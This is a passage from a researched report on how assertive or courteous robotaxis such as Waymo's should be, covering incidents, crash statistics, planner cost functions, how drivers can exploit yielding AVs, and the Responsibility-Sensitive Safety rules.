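Ludwick did say that the rules of the road can conflict, and gave the example of a delivery truck stopped in a lane that a double yellow line separates from oncoming traffic. Drivers behind the truck are not supposed to cross the line, but they are not supposed to obstruct traffic either. A human driver would go around the truck, and Ludwick said that Waymos now do the same.

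The conflict exists even though the truck caused the obstruction, because each car that waits behind it makes the obstruction longer and harder for the drivers behind to pass. Suppose the truck is 6 metres long, and a driver needs another 20 metres to pull out and back in. At 15 km/h she is in the oncoming lane for about 6 seconds. A car coming the other way at 40 km/h travels 69 metres in that time, so she needs about 95 metres of clear road. If 23 cars are already waiting behind the truck, each taking up 6.7 metres, passing the whole queue takes 43 seconds and requires about 660 metres of clear road, which few city streets offer.

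The number 23 comes from a real queue. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a video of 23 Waymos lined up behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. A Tesla driver filmed it nearly a year after Ludwick said the cars could handle this situation. Herger, who blogs about driverless cars, thinks the van was double-parked and a double solid line kept the Waymos from passing it. This is one person's reading of a video, and oncoming traffic or a poor view of the road may have held up the first car. If Herger is right, however, the software still does not cross the line in every case where a person would. Among 23 human drivers, somebody near the front would probably have lost patience and driven around the van. Cars running the same software are more likely to make the same choice, so a rule that is slightly too strict can block a street.

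The example has little to do with exploitation, because the truck driver would presumably have stopped there whoever was behind. The manoeuvre could endanger or delay drivers in the oncoming lane, who have priority and did not cause the problem. An AV that waits until their lane is clear does not impede them, but if it pulls out and makes them brake hard, it is driving aggressively, even though the truck blocked its only legal path.

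### People who test the cars

In September 2026, somebody filmed a man repeatedly stepping in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Carscoops' *PSA* says he hid behind a pole and jumped into the street in front of the car, then ran alongside it and stepped into the road again. He seems to have made two more attempts, though he stayed off the road in the last one. The Cybercab stopped every time, and a Jeep got stuck behind it until its driver changed lanes.

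People have been jumping in front of robotaxis for years. Herger (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot*, recalls that Kyle Vogt, founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, had a series of videos of people doing this to its cars, some late at night and possibly drunk.

Videos are good evidence that these stunts happen but very poor evidence of how often. If one in 10,000 Waymo rides involved a stunt like this, there would have been about 150 in California in September 2026 alone. A few videos a year are consistent with that rate or a far lower one, because most people who see a stunt do not film it and only the most striking videos spread.

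Like people who exploit AVs, the man in the video relied on the car to brake, but he didn't gain a place on the road by doing so. More assertive software would not have stopped him, since any acceptable AV must yield to a person standing in front of it. He also took a real risk, because even an alert AV cannot stop in time for someone who jumps out too close to it.

Other people immobilise the cars. SFist mentions pranksters who put orange traffic cones on the cars' bonnets, and wonders whether the cars will ever recognise the prank. Here too the car is not competing with another driver, so it needs better judgement about cones rather than a bolder approach to merging.

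Fleets have published much less about drivers who cut in or jump the queue, although this behavior matters more for everyday traffic. Waymo could presumably count such events, since its cars track the traffic around them, but its public safety figures cover only crashes. According to Hubbard's report, Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger, and guilt probably restrains drivers least when the car they cut off is empty.

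### Three robotaxis on a narrow street

Robotaxis from different companies have also begun to block one another. In October 2026, a video from Austin, Texas, showed a Waymo, a Cybercab and a Zoox stuck on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. The fullest account is *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. According to the person who filmed it, the Waymo kept edging forward and would not give way, while the Cybercab tried to back up for the other cars, reversing and advancing several times without clearing the jam. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) calls it the first three-way showdown on film, after earlier "duels" between two robotaxis.

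A simple model shows why one would expect two such cars to sort themselves out. Suppose they meet where only one can pass, and every few seconds each either backs off or edges forward. If the first backs off with probability q and the second with probability r, the jam clears when exactly one of them does, which has probability

q(1 − r) + r(1 − q)

Two very assertive cars that each back off 5% of the time have less than a 10% chance of clearing the jam in any round. Two very deferential cars that each back off 95% of the time have the same chance, because they keep retreating together. An assertive car facing a deferential one has a 90% chance. The Waymo and the Cybercab still got stuck, although one seems to have been assertive and the other deferential.

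There are several possible reasons. The model includes only two of the three cars that were on the street, so the Cybercab may have made room for the Waymo while the Zoox was still in the way. Backing off is also harder on a street lined with parked cars than at a junction, because the car has to reverse into a space big enough to let another car past. Or the Cybercab may have moved forward again before the Waymo had used the room it made. The video does not show what each car's software predicted the others would do, so it is not enough to determine the reason.

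Human drivers get out of such jams by waving each other through or making eye contact, as 凤凰网 points out, while the three companies' cars have no common way to negotiate. Each company can tune its cars to work well around people, who usually give up after a while, without learning how they behave around a rival's cars. A little extra assertiveness that helps with human drivers could make encounters between rival cars worse if every company adds it. The problem appeared first in Austin because, according to 凤凰网, it was the only city in the world where all three services were running. Waymo had about 250 cars there, Zoox had arrived in March 2026 and the Cybercab had opened to the public on 4 September.

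A second Austin standoff, in November, looks more like an ordinary mistake. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane, trapping a Cybercab between it and another Waymo. More courteous driving would not have prevented this, but a shared method for deciding which car should reverse might have ended it sooner.

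### How often the cars crash

Waymo's latest crash figures cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through the end of June 2026. The company calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 82% fewer causing any injury, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The figures include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault.

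The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary roads in the same areas, including people who are drunk or texting. Waymo takes human crashes from police records and adds an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it does not adjust for the time of day. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes the data and is legally required to report its crashes.

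The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, has checked the claim independently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers had in the same areas. In San Francisco the rate was only 35% lower.

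The human crash rate used for comparison depends heavily on which driving is counted and how. Waymo's figure for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Teoh and colleagues don't adjust for unreported crashes, and they include the whole urban area instead of concentrating on the busy streets where Waymo's cars mostly drive. Waymo's cars do better by either method, with 90% fewer injury crashes in Waymo's analysis and about 76% fewer in Teoh and colleagues'. Part of the advantage comes from having fewer people to injure, since the Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes.

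### Rear-end crashes and sideswipes

If cautious AVs surprise the people behind them, they should get rear-ended often. That was the worry in 2015, when most of the Google cars' minor accidents were of this kind. Teoh and colleagues' data show why such a share is misleading:

| | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-ended, as a share of all crashes | 20% | 11% |
| Rear-ended, per million miles | 0.26 | 0.43 |
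| Rear-ended someone else, per million miles | 0.04 | 0.43 |

Getting hit from behind makes up nearly twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' crashes, yet it happens to Waymo's cars less often per mile. The share is high because the cars have so few crashes of other kinds. (The table counts rear-end crashes only if they involved exactly two vehicles.)

The 40% reduction in getting rear-ended is uncertain because it rests on 13 crashes. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase, so the data are barely compatible with no difference. Waymo's caution is therefore unlikely to have caused many extra rear-end crashes, though it may have caused a few that the cars' smoother driving offset. An AV can almost eliminate running into others by constantly monitoring the road, but it can do much less about a driver behind it who is looking at a phone.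 Getting rear-ended would therefore probably fall less than running into others, whatever the AV's driving style.

Waymo's newer figures show a similar pattern for injuries. Its cars had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes by June 2026, while Waymo would expect human drivers to have had 169. Front-to-rear crashes made up nearly half of its cars' injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. Waymo does not separate crashes in which its car was hit from those in which its car hit someone else.

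Sideswipes are more relevant to cut-ins, because many happen when a driver moves into a lane that another car already occupies. NHTSA (2026), the American road safety regulator, counted 303 sideswipes between AVs and vehicles going the same way, and the other vehicle struck the AV in 94% of them. For the average driver, that share is about 50%, because every two-car sideswipe has one car that strikes and one that is struck.

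This is another share rather than a rate, so it doesn't show that people carelessly cut in on AVs. Waymo's cars had 9 sideswipes in Teoh and colleagues' data, or 0.18 per million miles, compared with 0.77 for human drivers. In roughly half of the human drivers' sideswipes, or about 0.39 per million miles, the other driver was the one moving over. Even if that was true of all nine Waymo sideswipes, it happened to Waymo's cars only about half as often.

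None of these figures measures exploitation directly. When a driver goes when it is the AV's turn or squeezes in front of it, the AV normally brakes, so there is no crash to report. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections by June 2026, where human drivers would have had 404. That is an impressive safety record, but it could be the same even if people ignored the cars' right of way every day.

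### Before and after the change of style

No published study seems to compare crashes, near misses or cut-ins before and after Waymo made its cars more assertive. Teoh and colleagues' data end in December 2024, before observers reported the change, and Waymo's totals combine everything since it began driving without people at the wheel. However, successive totals allow a crude comparison. EVMagz reported the totals to June 2025, Waymo published an update to the end of that year, and Waymo (2026) gives the totals to March 2026.

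| Data up to | Driverless miles | Reduction in crashes with serious injuries | Reduction in crashes with airbag deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 96 million | 91% | 79% |
| December 2025 | about 170 million | 92% | 83% |
| March 2026 | over 220 million | 94% | 82% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% | 82% |

Airbag crashes are the better guide, because Waymo has had only about three crashes with serious injuries. The last figure in the table is 81.7% before rounding. If human drivers' crash rate per mile was the same throughout, the reduction over the 175.3 million miles driven after June 2025 was

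(0.817 × 271.3 − 0.79 × 96) / 175.3 = 0.83

or 83%, compared with 79% before. There is no sign that the bolder cars crash more, but there are good reasons not to credit the new style with the improvement. Phoenix's share of the miles fell from 48% to 34% as Waymo grew elsewhere, the company changed much else in its software, and some of the new behaviour was already on the road by June 2025.

Raw crash counts are even less useful for judging the new style, because they can rise as a fleet grows even when its crash rate falls. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled, to more than 210 according to Song (2026), in *Waymo Robotaxi*. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that the fleet was growing, that its crash rate per mile fell and that most of the crashes were minor.

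Crash figures leave out close calls, and a car that starts rolling behind a pedestrian or passes closer to a cyclist would probably cause many of them for each injury. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with both pedestrians and cyclists. Without a rate from before the change, nobody can say whether they have become more common.

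Rear-end crashes would be a fairer test of Ludwick's and Margines's reasoning, because a more predictable car should surprise fewer of the people behind it. However, the 13 crashes from before 2025 are too few for a useful comparison. If the rate then fell by a third, giving 30 such crashes in the next 175 million miles, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a 66% fall to a 26% rise. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. For this question, the bigger problem is that Waymo drove so few miles in its cautious years.

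## How planning software trades the car's own delay against other people's inconvenience

Making a car more assertive, as Waymo did, means changing its planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed. Many planners compare possible manoeuvres using a cost function, a formula that scores each one on factors such as delay, discomfort and risk. The less weight the formula gives to other people's inconvenience, the more often the car goes first and other drivers have to adjust. Researchers have published many of these formulas, so anyone can work out when a car using one would yield and how a human driver could make it yield.

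### One merge, step by step

Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction*, describe a planner for joining a main road. Suppose an AV is driving up a ramp at 46 km/h while a driver on the main road approaches the place where the two roads join. The planner repeats this loop:

1. Predict. A neural network uses the driver's movements so far to estimate things that the AV can't measure directly, such as her preferred speed, the gap she likes to keep and how much attention she pays to cars on the ramp.
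2. List the options. There are five: merge, give way, drive more aggressively, drive less aggressively, or carry on as before.
3. Score them. The software simulates what might follow from each option, including how the driver would react, and adds up rewards and penalties.
4. Act. The AV starts the option with the best average score.
5. Observe and repeat. When a merge or a give-way manoeuvre ends, or after one second for the other options, the planner updates its estimate of the driver and starts again.

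The AV gains 5 points for completing the merge and loses 0.3 for every step of the loop before that. It loses 5 if another driver has to brake harder than 4 metres per second squared. It loses 10 if it is less than 1.3 seconds ahead of the driver behind, or if their time to collision falls below 3.3 seconds. Points shrink by 10% for every step into the future.

These numbers set the exchange rate between the AV's time and other people's trouble. If the AV can merge at once by forcing one driver to brake hard, it scores 5 − 5 = 0. If it waits k steps and then merges without troubling anyone, it scores about

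5 × 0.9^k − 3 × (1 − 0.9^k)

where the second part is the total penalty for waiting. The result is above zero for up to nine steps, so the AV would wait nine steps to spare someone a hard brake, but not ten. It would never merge if that meant breaching one of the safety limits, because this scores 5 − 10 = −5, while waiting for ever scores −3.

In Arbabi and colleagues' simulator, a normal driver on the main road makes room for a merging AV if the AV needs less than half as long as she does to reach the merge point. A very aggressive driver makes room only if the AV needs less than a tenth as long. When a normal driver was approaching, the AV merged ahead of her and reached the main road after 11.9 seconds. When an aggressive driver was in the same position, the AV let her pass and reached the main road after 12.9 seconds, so giving way delayed it by only one second.

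The software was much too slow for a real car. In these tests, it ran 150 rounds of simulation for each decision, at about 0.2 seconds a round, so each decision took about 30 seconds, while the AV might need a decision every second.

### Why a cautious planner can freeze

Whether an AV can merge into dense traffic depends heavily on how it predicts what other drivers will do. Traditional planners forecast where each car would go, then looked for a path that kept out of its way. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes this as treating human-driven vehicles like moving obstacles, and says this is physically safe but makes AVs defensive and hard to read.

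Suppose traffic on the main road is moving at 18 km/h with 6 metres between cars. The AV is 4.5 metres long and needs 3 metres of clearance at each end, so it can only enter a gap of at least 10.5 metres. If its planner assumes that nobody will change speed, every gap stays at 6 metres, so it rejects every merge as unsafe and the AV waits at the end of the ramp until the traffic thins out. But people merge every day into gaps that other drivers open for them. If one driver slows by 1 metre per second, the gap in front of her grows to 10.5 metres in 4.5 seconds.

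Trautman and Krause called this the freezing robot problem in a 2010 paper about robots moving through crowds. They argued that more accurate forecasts of each person's path would not solve it, because people get through crowds by making room for one another. A forecast that leaves this out can show no way through even when one exists. In *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios*, Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) likewise warn that an AV that ignores other drivers' willingness to cooperate may never merge into dense traffic that has priority over it.

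A frozen AV can look like an exploited one because in both cases a line of drivers passes a waiting car. But the drivers passing a frozen AV might pass a timid human driver in the same way.

### Planning around people's reactions

An AV can avoid freezing by predicting how people will respond to it. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, developed a planner that works out the human driver's best reply to each plan and then scores the two together. It chooses the plan u that maximises

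R(u, h(u))

where h(u) is the driver's predicted response and R is the AV's reward, which is a cost function turned upside down so that higher is better. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues contrasts the two approaches. If the planner treats the driver as a moving obstacle, the AV merges behind her. If it treats her as someone who will react, the AV merges ahead of her and expects her to brake.

The driver and the AV are each predicting what the other will do, so each prediction depends on the other. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) avoids this circularity by assuming that the AV acts first and the driver responds, which game theorists call a Stackelberg or leader–follower game. This assumption favors the AV, because whoever commits first in a game of chicken gets the gap, but a real driver may not accept the role of follower.

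The ability to predict reactions also lets an AV force people to accommodate it. If a driver will brake to avoid a crash, the AV loses no time by cutting in close ahead of her, so a formula that counts only the AV's own time will favour doing so. *Maximizing Road Capacity* acknowledges that maximising the AV's reward can "implicitly manipulate" what a human driver does. Sadigh and colleagues' car blocked two lanes to make people move to a third, although nobody had programmed that tactic. It could also influence drivers politely, by backing up slightly at an intersection so that the human driver would go first.

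An AV's attempt to help another driver can still be unpleasant for that driver. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a simulated AV brakes in front of a fast driver until she changes lanes. The braking is meant to help her into the widest gap in the faster lane, but a real driver might notice only that the car in front had slowed down for no apparent reason.

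People may also stop responding to such tactics. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) reports an experiment in which people repeatedly met an AV that was trying to make them slow down. By the end, online participants chose to pass it significantly more often on a highway and at an intersection. They rarely yielded at a roundabout even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. Simulator participants also got further along the road in their last meeting than in their first.

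*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same problem, attributes it to planners that expect a person to respond the same way every time. After an AV has merged in front of a driver several times, she may accelerate to shut it out. The planner proposed in the paper also predicts how a manoeuvre will change her behaviour in later encounters. In a simulator study with 20 drivers, it maintained its influence on them across repeated encounters better than earlier methods did. Sagheb and colleagues also say, as motivation for their work, that an AV that always yields may teach people to drive aggressively around it, but they did not test this.

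### Putting a price on inconvenience

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, noticed that as planners got better at predicting reactions, the cars went from too conservative to too aggressive. They proposed adding the other driver's inconvenience to the AV's costs:

total cost = AV's own cost + λ × max(0, H − H₀)

H is the inconvenience the manoeuvre causes the human driver through lost speed, discomfort and risk, and H₀ is the inconvenience she would have faced otherwise. The courtesy weight, λ, sets how much her inconvenience affects the AV's choice, from no effect at zero to a greater effect as λ rises. The software penalises a manoeuvre that makes her worse off than H₀ but does not reward one that makes her better off, because people tend to mind losses more than they value gains.

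The formula requires a decision about what "otherwise" means. Sun and colleagues tried three versions of H₀:

- the AV was not on the road at all
- the AV did everything it could to help her
- the AV carried on as it was.

The choice of H₀ matters when, for example, a human driver wants to turn right onto a road where the AV is approaching. If H₀ is based on the AV being absent or helpful, she could have turned at once, so making her wait counts as an inconvenience and a courteous AV slows down. If H₀ is based on the AV carrying on as before, she would have had to wait anyway, so even a courteous AV goes first. This last baseline is closest to respecting the AV's right of way.

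In simulated lane changes, a higher courtesy weight made the AV leave a larger gap in front of the human driver, who then braked less. When the human driver was going slightly faster, the courteous AV merged behind her. With a very high weight, an AV that needed to pass an obstruction backed up to block the car behind it so that an oncoming human driver could get through undisturbed. The formula included only the oncoming driver's inconvenience, so the AV was courteous to that driver at the expense of the one behind.

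Sun and colleagues also tested whether human drivers behave as if they had a courtesy weight. They took 153 lane changes recorded on Interstate 80 in California, fitted a cost function to 100 of them and used it to reproduce the other 53. The function matched the real paths much more closely when it included courtesy. This is good evidence that the courtesy term helps to predict lane changes, but weaker evidence that drivers are kind, because a driver may leave more room for the car behind simply to avoid being hit.

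Sun and colleagues call the weight on other people's inconvenience "difficult to set", and warn that copying human drivers may not produce the behaviour we want from AVs. They suggest that engineers might make AVs more courteous than people, particularly when nobody is on board. This makes sense if delay matters only to passengers, but it would make empty cars even easier to exploit, and people probably feel least guilty about cutting those off.

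### Selfishness and social value

Suppose an AV can merge ahead of a driver, which delays only her, by 2 seconds, or behind her, which delays only the AV, by 5 seconds. If the software multiplies her delay by a courtesy weight λ, it compares 2λ with 5 and merges ahead when λ is below 2.5. An AV that counts her time twice as heavily as its own (λ = 2) would therefore still go first.

Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, express the same trade-off with a selfishness factor α. Their planner maximises

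α × AV's reward + (1 − α) × human's reward

so α is 1 for an AV that cares only about its own goal, 0.5 for one that treats both goals equally and 0 for one that cares only about the human driver's.

A year later, Schwarting and colleagues borrowed a measure from social psychology called social value orientation. It expresses someone's attitude to others as an angle φ, with

utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward

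A person with an angle of 0° is selfish, one with 45° gives both people equal weight, and one with 90° is purely altruistic. A person with a negative angle is competitive and would give something up to make the other worse off. Schwarting and colleagues used the angle to control an AV and also to predict human drivers, since a driver with a high angle is more likely to make room.

Bansal and colleagues tested their version on 21 volunteers, who used a keyboard to drive a simulated car that had to swap lanes with an AV before the road ended, 100 or 200 metres ahead. They kept only the results of the 19 volunteers who had driving licences. They did not tell participants that software controlled the other car.

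| Selfishness factor | Human failed to change lanes | AV failed to change lanes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| 0.2 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 6.7% |

The AV and the human drivers both failed least often when the factor was 0.6. The human drivers also changed lanes significantly faster with that AV than with the fully selfish one. But the failure rates are based on very few failures, since there were only 325 trials in all. The AV's rates at 0.6 and 1 are consistent with one failure in 47 trials and four in 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

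The completely unselfish AV failed half the time, but not because people exploited it. Its formula didn't favor either lane, so it drifted between them even after the human driver had finished and the road was clear. Participants rated it the least considerate of all. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people call a driver considerate only if she seems to act rationally.

Swapping lanes is also an unusually cooperative task, because each driver needs the other to get out of the way. A driver on a main road may gain nothing by letting an AV merge from a ramp, so the setting that was best for both sides in this experiment might leave the AV waiting there.

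### Manufactured inconvenience

Now suppose that the driver in the worked example sees the AV's indicator and speeds up. If the AV merges ahead of her, she will have to brake from a higher speed and will lose 4 seconds instead of 2. The AV now merges ahead only if 4λ is less than 5, so the threshold for λ falls from 2.5 to 1.25. An AV with a courtesy weight of 2 would have merged ahead before, because the weighted delay was 4, compared with 5 for merging behind. The weighted delay for merging ahead is now 8, so the AV yields. The driver has avoided losing 2 seconds by increasing the delay that the merge would cause her.

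All three measures have this weakness. The table converts between them, assuming that rewards are simply seconds saved.

| | Courtesy weight | Selfishness factor | Social value orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both people's time counts equally | 1 | 0.5 | 45° |
| AV merges ahead at her original speed | below 2.5 | above 0.29 | below 68° |
| AV merges ahead after she speeds up | below 1.25 | above 0.44 | below 51° |

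Speeding up is risky for the human driver, because she loses 4 seconds instead of 2 if the AV merges anyway. On average, she gains if the AV is more than 50% likely to yield. She can try this without knowing anything about cost functions, as long as she has noticed that these cars drop back when somebody accelerates.

The trick works only on AVs with a weight between 1.25 and 2.5. Those with a lower weight merge ahead of her anyway, and those with a higher weight would have yielded even if she had kept her original speed. But she can make less courteous AVs yield too by accelerating harder. If the merge would delay her by 6 seconds, even an AV that gives her time the same weight as its own yields. Once she is close enough, any AV has to yield, whatever its weight, because merging would breach its required safe distance.

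None of Sun and colleagues' three versions of H₀ prevents this. They all start from the driver's current speed and position, so the speed she has just gained counts in her favour. A planner could instead measure her inconvenience from her speed before the AV signalled, which would be a form of contingent yielding (giving way or not depending on what the other driver has just done). But she may have had an innocent reason to accelerate, such as a higher speed limit.

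### Guessing what kind of driver is coming

Arbabi and colleagues tested their planner against a driver who behaved in nearly this way. They reasoned that if AVs became known for putting safety first, some people might turn "combative" towards them. In their simulation, the driver on the main road behaved normally at first, and the AV sped up to merge ahead of her. After 3 seconds she became aggressive and accelerated to close the gap. The planner abandoned the merge, and the AV braked quickly to a stop near the end of the merging zone to let her pass.

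This was the safe choice, and it shows why it helps to update the estimate of a driver during a merge. In 100 random traffic scenarios, the planner had no safety violations once it had enough rounds of simulation, while a version that assumed everyone drove normally often took dangerous risks. But the combative driver still got the place she wanted, so although estimating her style made the AV better at avoiding a crash with her, it gave her no reason to drive differently next time.

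The planner in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) goes further and provokes a reaction from the other driver. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players adjust their strategies gradually instead of calculating the perfect move. A number ω between 0 and 1 represents how much the driver cares about speed relative to comfort. The planner starts with ω in the middle of the range, predicts whether she will accelerate or yield, and narrows the range when the prediction is wrong.

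In one simulation, the AV accelerated on the ramp after about 2 seconds. Half a second later, the driver alongside sped up to keep it out. The planner rated her as aggressive, and the AV merged ahead of a more patient driver further back. When the same driver was conservative, the AV merged ahead of her instead. When all the drivers were aggressive, the AV kept slowing down until it got onto the road. Across 100 tests, Liu and colleagues' planner caused no collisions and gave a smoother ride than three other game-theory planners, one of which crashed in 6% of its tests.

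The planner's weak point is its assumption that a driver's style never changes. If a usually patient driver accelerates briefly when the AV tests her, the planner might treat her as aggressive for the rest of the merge. It would probably perform badly with the driver in Arbabi and colleagues' test, who changed style halfway through.

It is unclear how often an AV needs to provoke people to find out how they drive. Arbabi and colleagues compared their planner with one with no incentive to act just to gain information, and found that such actions gave no significant advantage on average. *Active Probing* describes a case in which they do help. A fast driver stuck behind an AV has to match its speed, so a planner that only observes her will underestimate the speed she wants. On an on-ramp, a driver's ordinary movements may already reveal enough.

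Aggression is also easy to recognise, which probably makes it easy to fake. Chandra, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, rate drivers by how much they speed, overtake and weave during five seconds of driving. When they showed 27 people two simulated cars, 26 picked out the aggressive one. The researchers' planner yields to aggressive drivers and keeps further away from them.

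Yielding to a driver who seems aggressive is sensible in a single merge, because a driver who really is reckless may not brake. Over thousands of merges, however, it leaves patient drivers to make the room. If people can see this happening, a planner that estimates driving style could encourage exploitation even though it has never yielded to a patient driver without a good reason.

### Planners that learn

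Engineers can also train a neural network to choose manoeuvres without giving it a courtesy weight. Its assertiveness then depends on the driving it learns from and the rewards it receives in training. Hu and colleagues trained one by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and does more of whatever earns a reward. The network first practised for 20,000 rounds among simulated cars that never yielded to merging traffic. It then practised for 50,000 rounds among copies of itself that varied in how cooperative they were and could learn to make room for each other.

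Hu and colleagues controlled assertiveness through rewards. A car gained points for completing the merge and lost points for colliding, with a larger loss if the other car had priority. The reward for completing the merge depended on how cooperative the car was supposed to be. The researchers say a smaller reward makes a car hurry, and so cooperate less, because points lose value with time.

The opposite seems more likely. Suppose that a collision carries a 100-point penalty, that going now has a 1% risk of one, and that waiting five steps is safe but reduces the prize by 41%. With a prize of 10 points, going now is worth about 8.9 and waiting 5.9, so the car goes. With a prize of 1 point, going is worth about −0.01 and waiting 0.59, so it waits. Other parts of the training may reverse this, so it can be hard to tell even whether a change in a learned planner's reward will make the car bolder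 or more timid, whereas an engineer can calculate when an AV with an explicit courtesy weight will yield.

A network that learns by copying human drivers picks up their assertiveness instead. This may make an AV easier to predict, but recordings of people driving around each other contain few drivers who expect the other car to yield whatever they do, so the network may be unprepared for people who exploit AVs. Arbabi and colleagues had a related problem with their network for predicting other drivers, which had learned from traffic without collisions and made poor forecasts when a crash was close. They added the explicit penalty for getting too close to deal with this, so their planner combines learned predictions with hand-set limits.

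### How drivers rate merging AVs

Researchers have tested most of these planners only with simulated drivers, which provide no evidence of whether a merge feels rude to a person. In *Would You Trust a Vehicle Merging into Your Lane?*, Goto and Eder (2023) asked 25 people to drive in slow traffic in virtual reality while an automated car tried to merge ahead of them from a lane that was ending. Each person experienced 12 merges and rated the automated car's behaviour from 0 to 10.

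People trusted the car significantly more and found it more cooperative when it made room behind the vehicle in front by braking gently (0.5 metres per second squared) rather than sharply (2 metres per second squared). But they trusted it less if it waited 3 seconds rather than 1 between signalling and braking. When the end of the lane was close, gentle braking reduced trust because the merge took longer. Starting near the participant's car, rather than near the one in front, also led to more failed merges.

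A cost function that counts only a driver's delay and braking would miss some of the inconvenience, because hesitation can bother people even when it causes little of either. The result supports starting manoeuvres promptly, but not necessarily accepting smaller gaps. The ratings measure trust, which may make drivers more willing either to make room for an AV or to cut in on it.

*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) tested a version of Sadigh and colleagues' planner, which its creators had originally tried on eight people. Twenty participants drove in pairs in virtual reality and completed 40 merges each. Half of the merges were with an AV, though the researchers had told participants they would meet only each other. Participants looked at the other car for significantly longer when it was an AV, and were less likely to feel safe at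 the end of the merge. About 3% of merges with AVs and 1% of merges between people involved a crash, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers had to adjust the planner's weights for their simulator, so a different setting might have felt safer. The simulator also had no mirrors, which made it harder to keep track of any car alongside.

Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed that some cars drove differently, even though nobody had told them about the AVs. Seven of them said they became more cautious around those cars, for example by keeping further away or letting them go first. Five took the initiative instead, in some cases by speeding up to get ahead. If drivers on real roads react the same way, a pushy AV will get more room from some people but provoke others into trying to reach the gap first.

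## Safety limits that an assertive car must keep

A low courtesy weight should make an AV quicker to take its turn without making it more likely to crash. Engineers can try to ensure this with a separate monitor that checks the planner's chosen path against a fixed safety rule and rejects any path that breaks it before the car acts. They can then make the planner as assertive or complicated as they like. The engineering association IEEE (2022) gives this pairing of planner and monitor as an example design in an overview of its standard on safety models.

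The courtesy weight then affects only the choice among manoeuvres that pass the check. An AV with a weight of zero may merge ahead of a driver and delay her by 2 seconds. But if the merge would leave her too little room to stop, the AV has to merge behind her, whatever its weight. How much this restrains the AV depends on what counts as too little room.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known rule of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving technology. They point out that no car can guarantee never to be in a crash, because a car in the middle lane of a motorway has no escape if its neighbours swerve into it. RSS therefore has a narrower aim, which is that the AV should never cause a crash and should make up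 for other people's reasonable mistakes. It has five rules:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Leave enough room when you cut in.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take extra care where your view is blocked.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

The third rule means that priority never entitles an AV to drive into someone. If its light is green but another car is stuck in the junction, the AV must brake as long as it has room to. But it does not have to wait for everyone who looks as if they might go. When the AV has priority, it can drive on if the other driver could still stop before entering its path.

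Suppose a driver at a four-way stop creeps forward at 1 metre per second when it is the AV's turn. If the AV's software assumes that she might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for half a second and then brake at 4, she could travel another 1.25 metres. The AV can go if she is further than that from its path, so rolling forward half a metre often won't stop it. If the software assumes she might accelerate for a full second before braking, the distance becomes 3.1 metres, and the same creeping holds the AV back much more often.

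Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a stricter reading of "careful", in which an AV would enter a gap only if everyone else could carry on undisturbed. They rejected it because such an AV would block traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into formal logic, describes RSS as permission to drive assertively and an obligation not to drive aggressively. It also calls the line between assertive and aggressive driving social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

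### The minimum following distance

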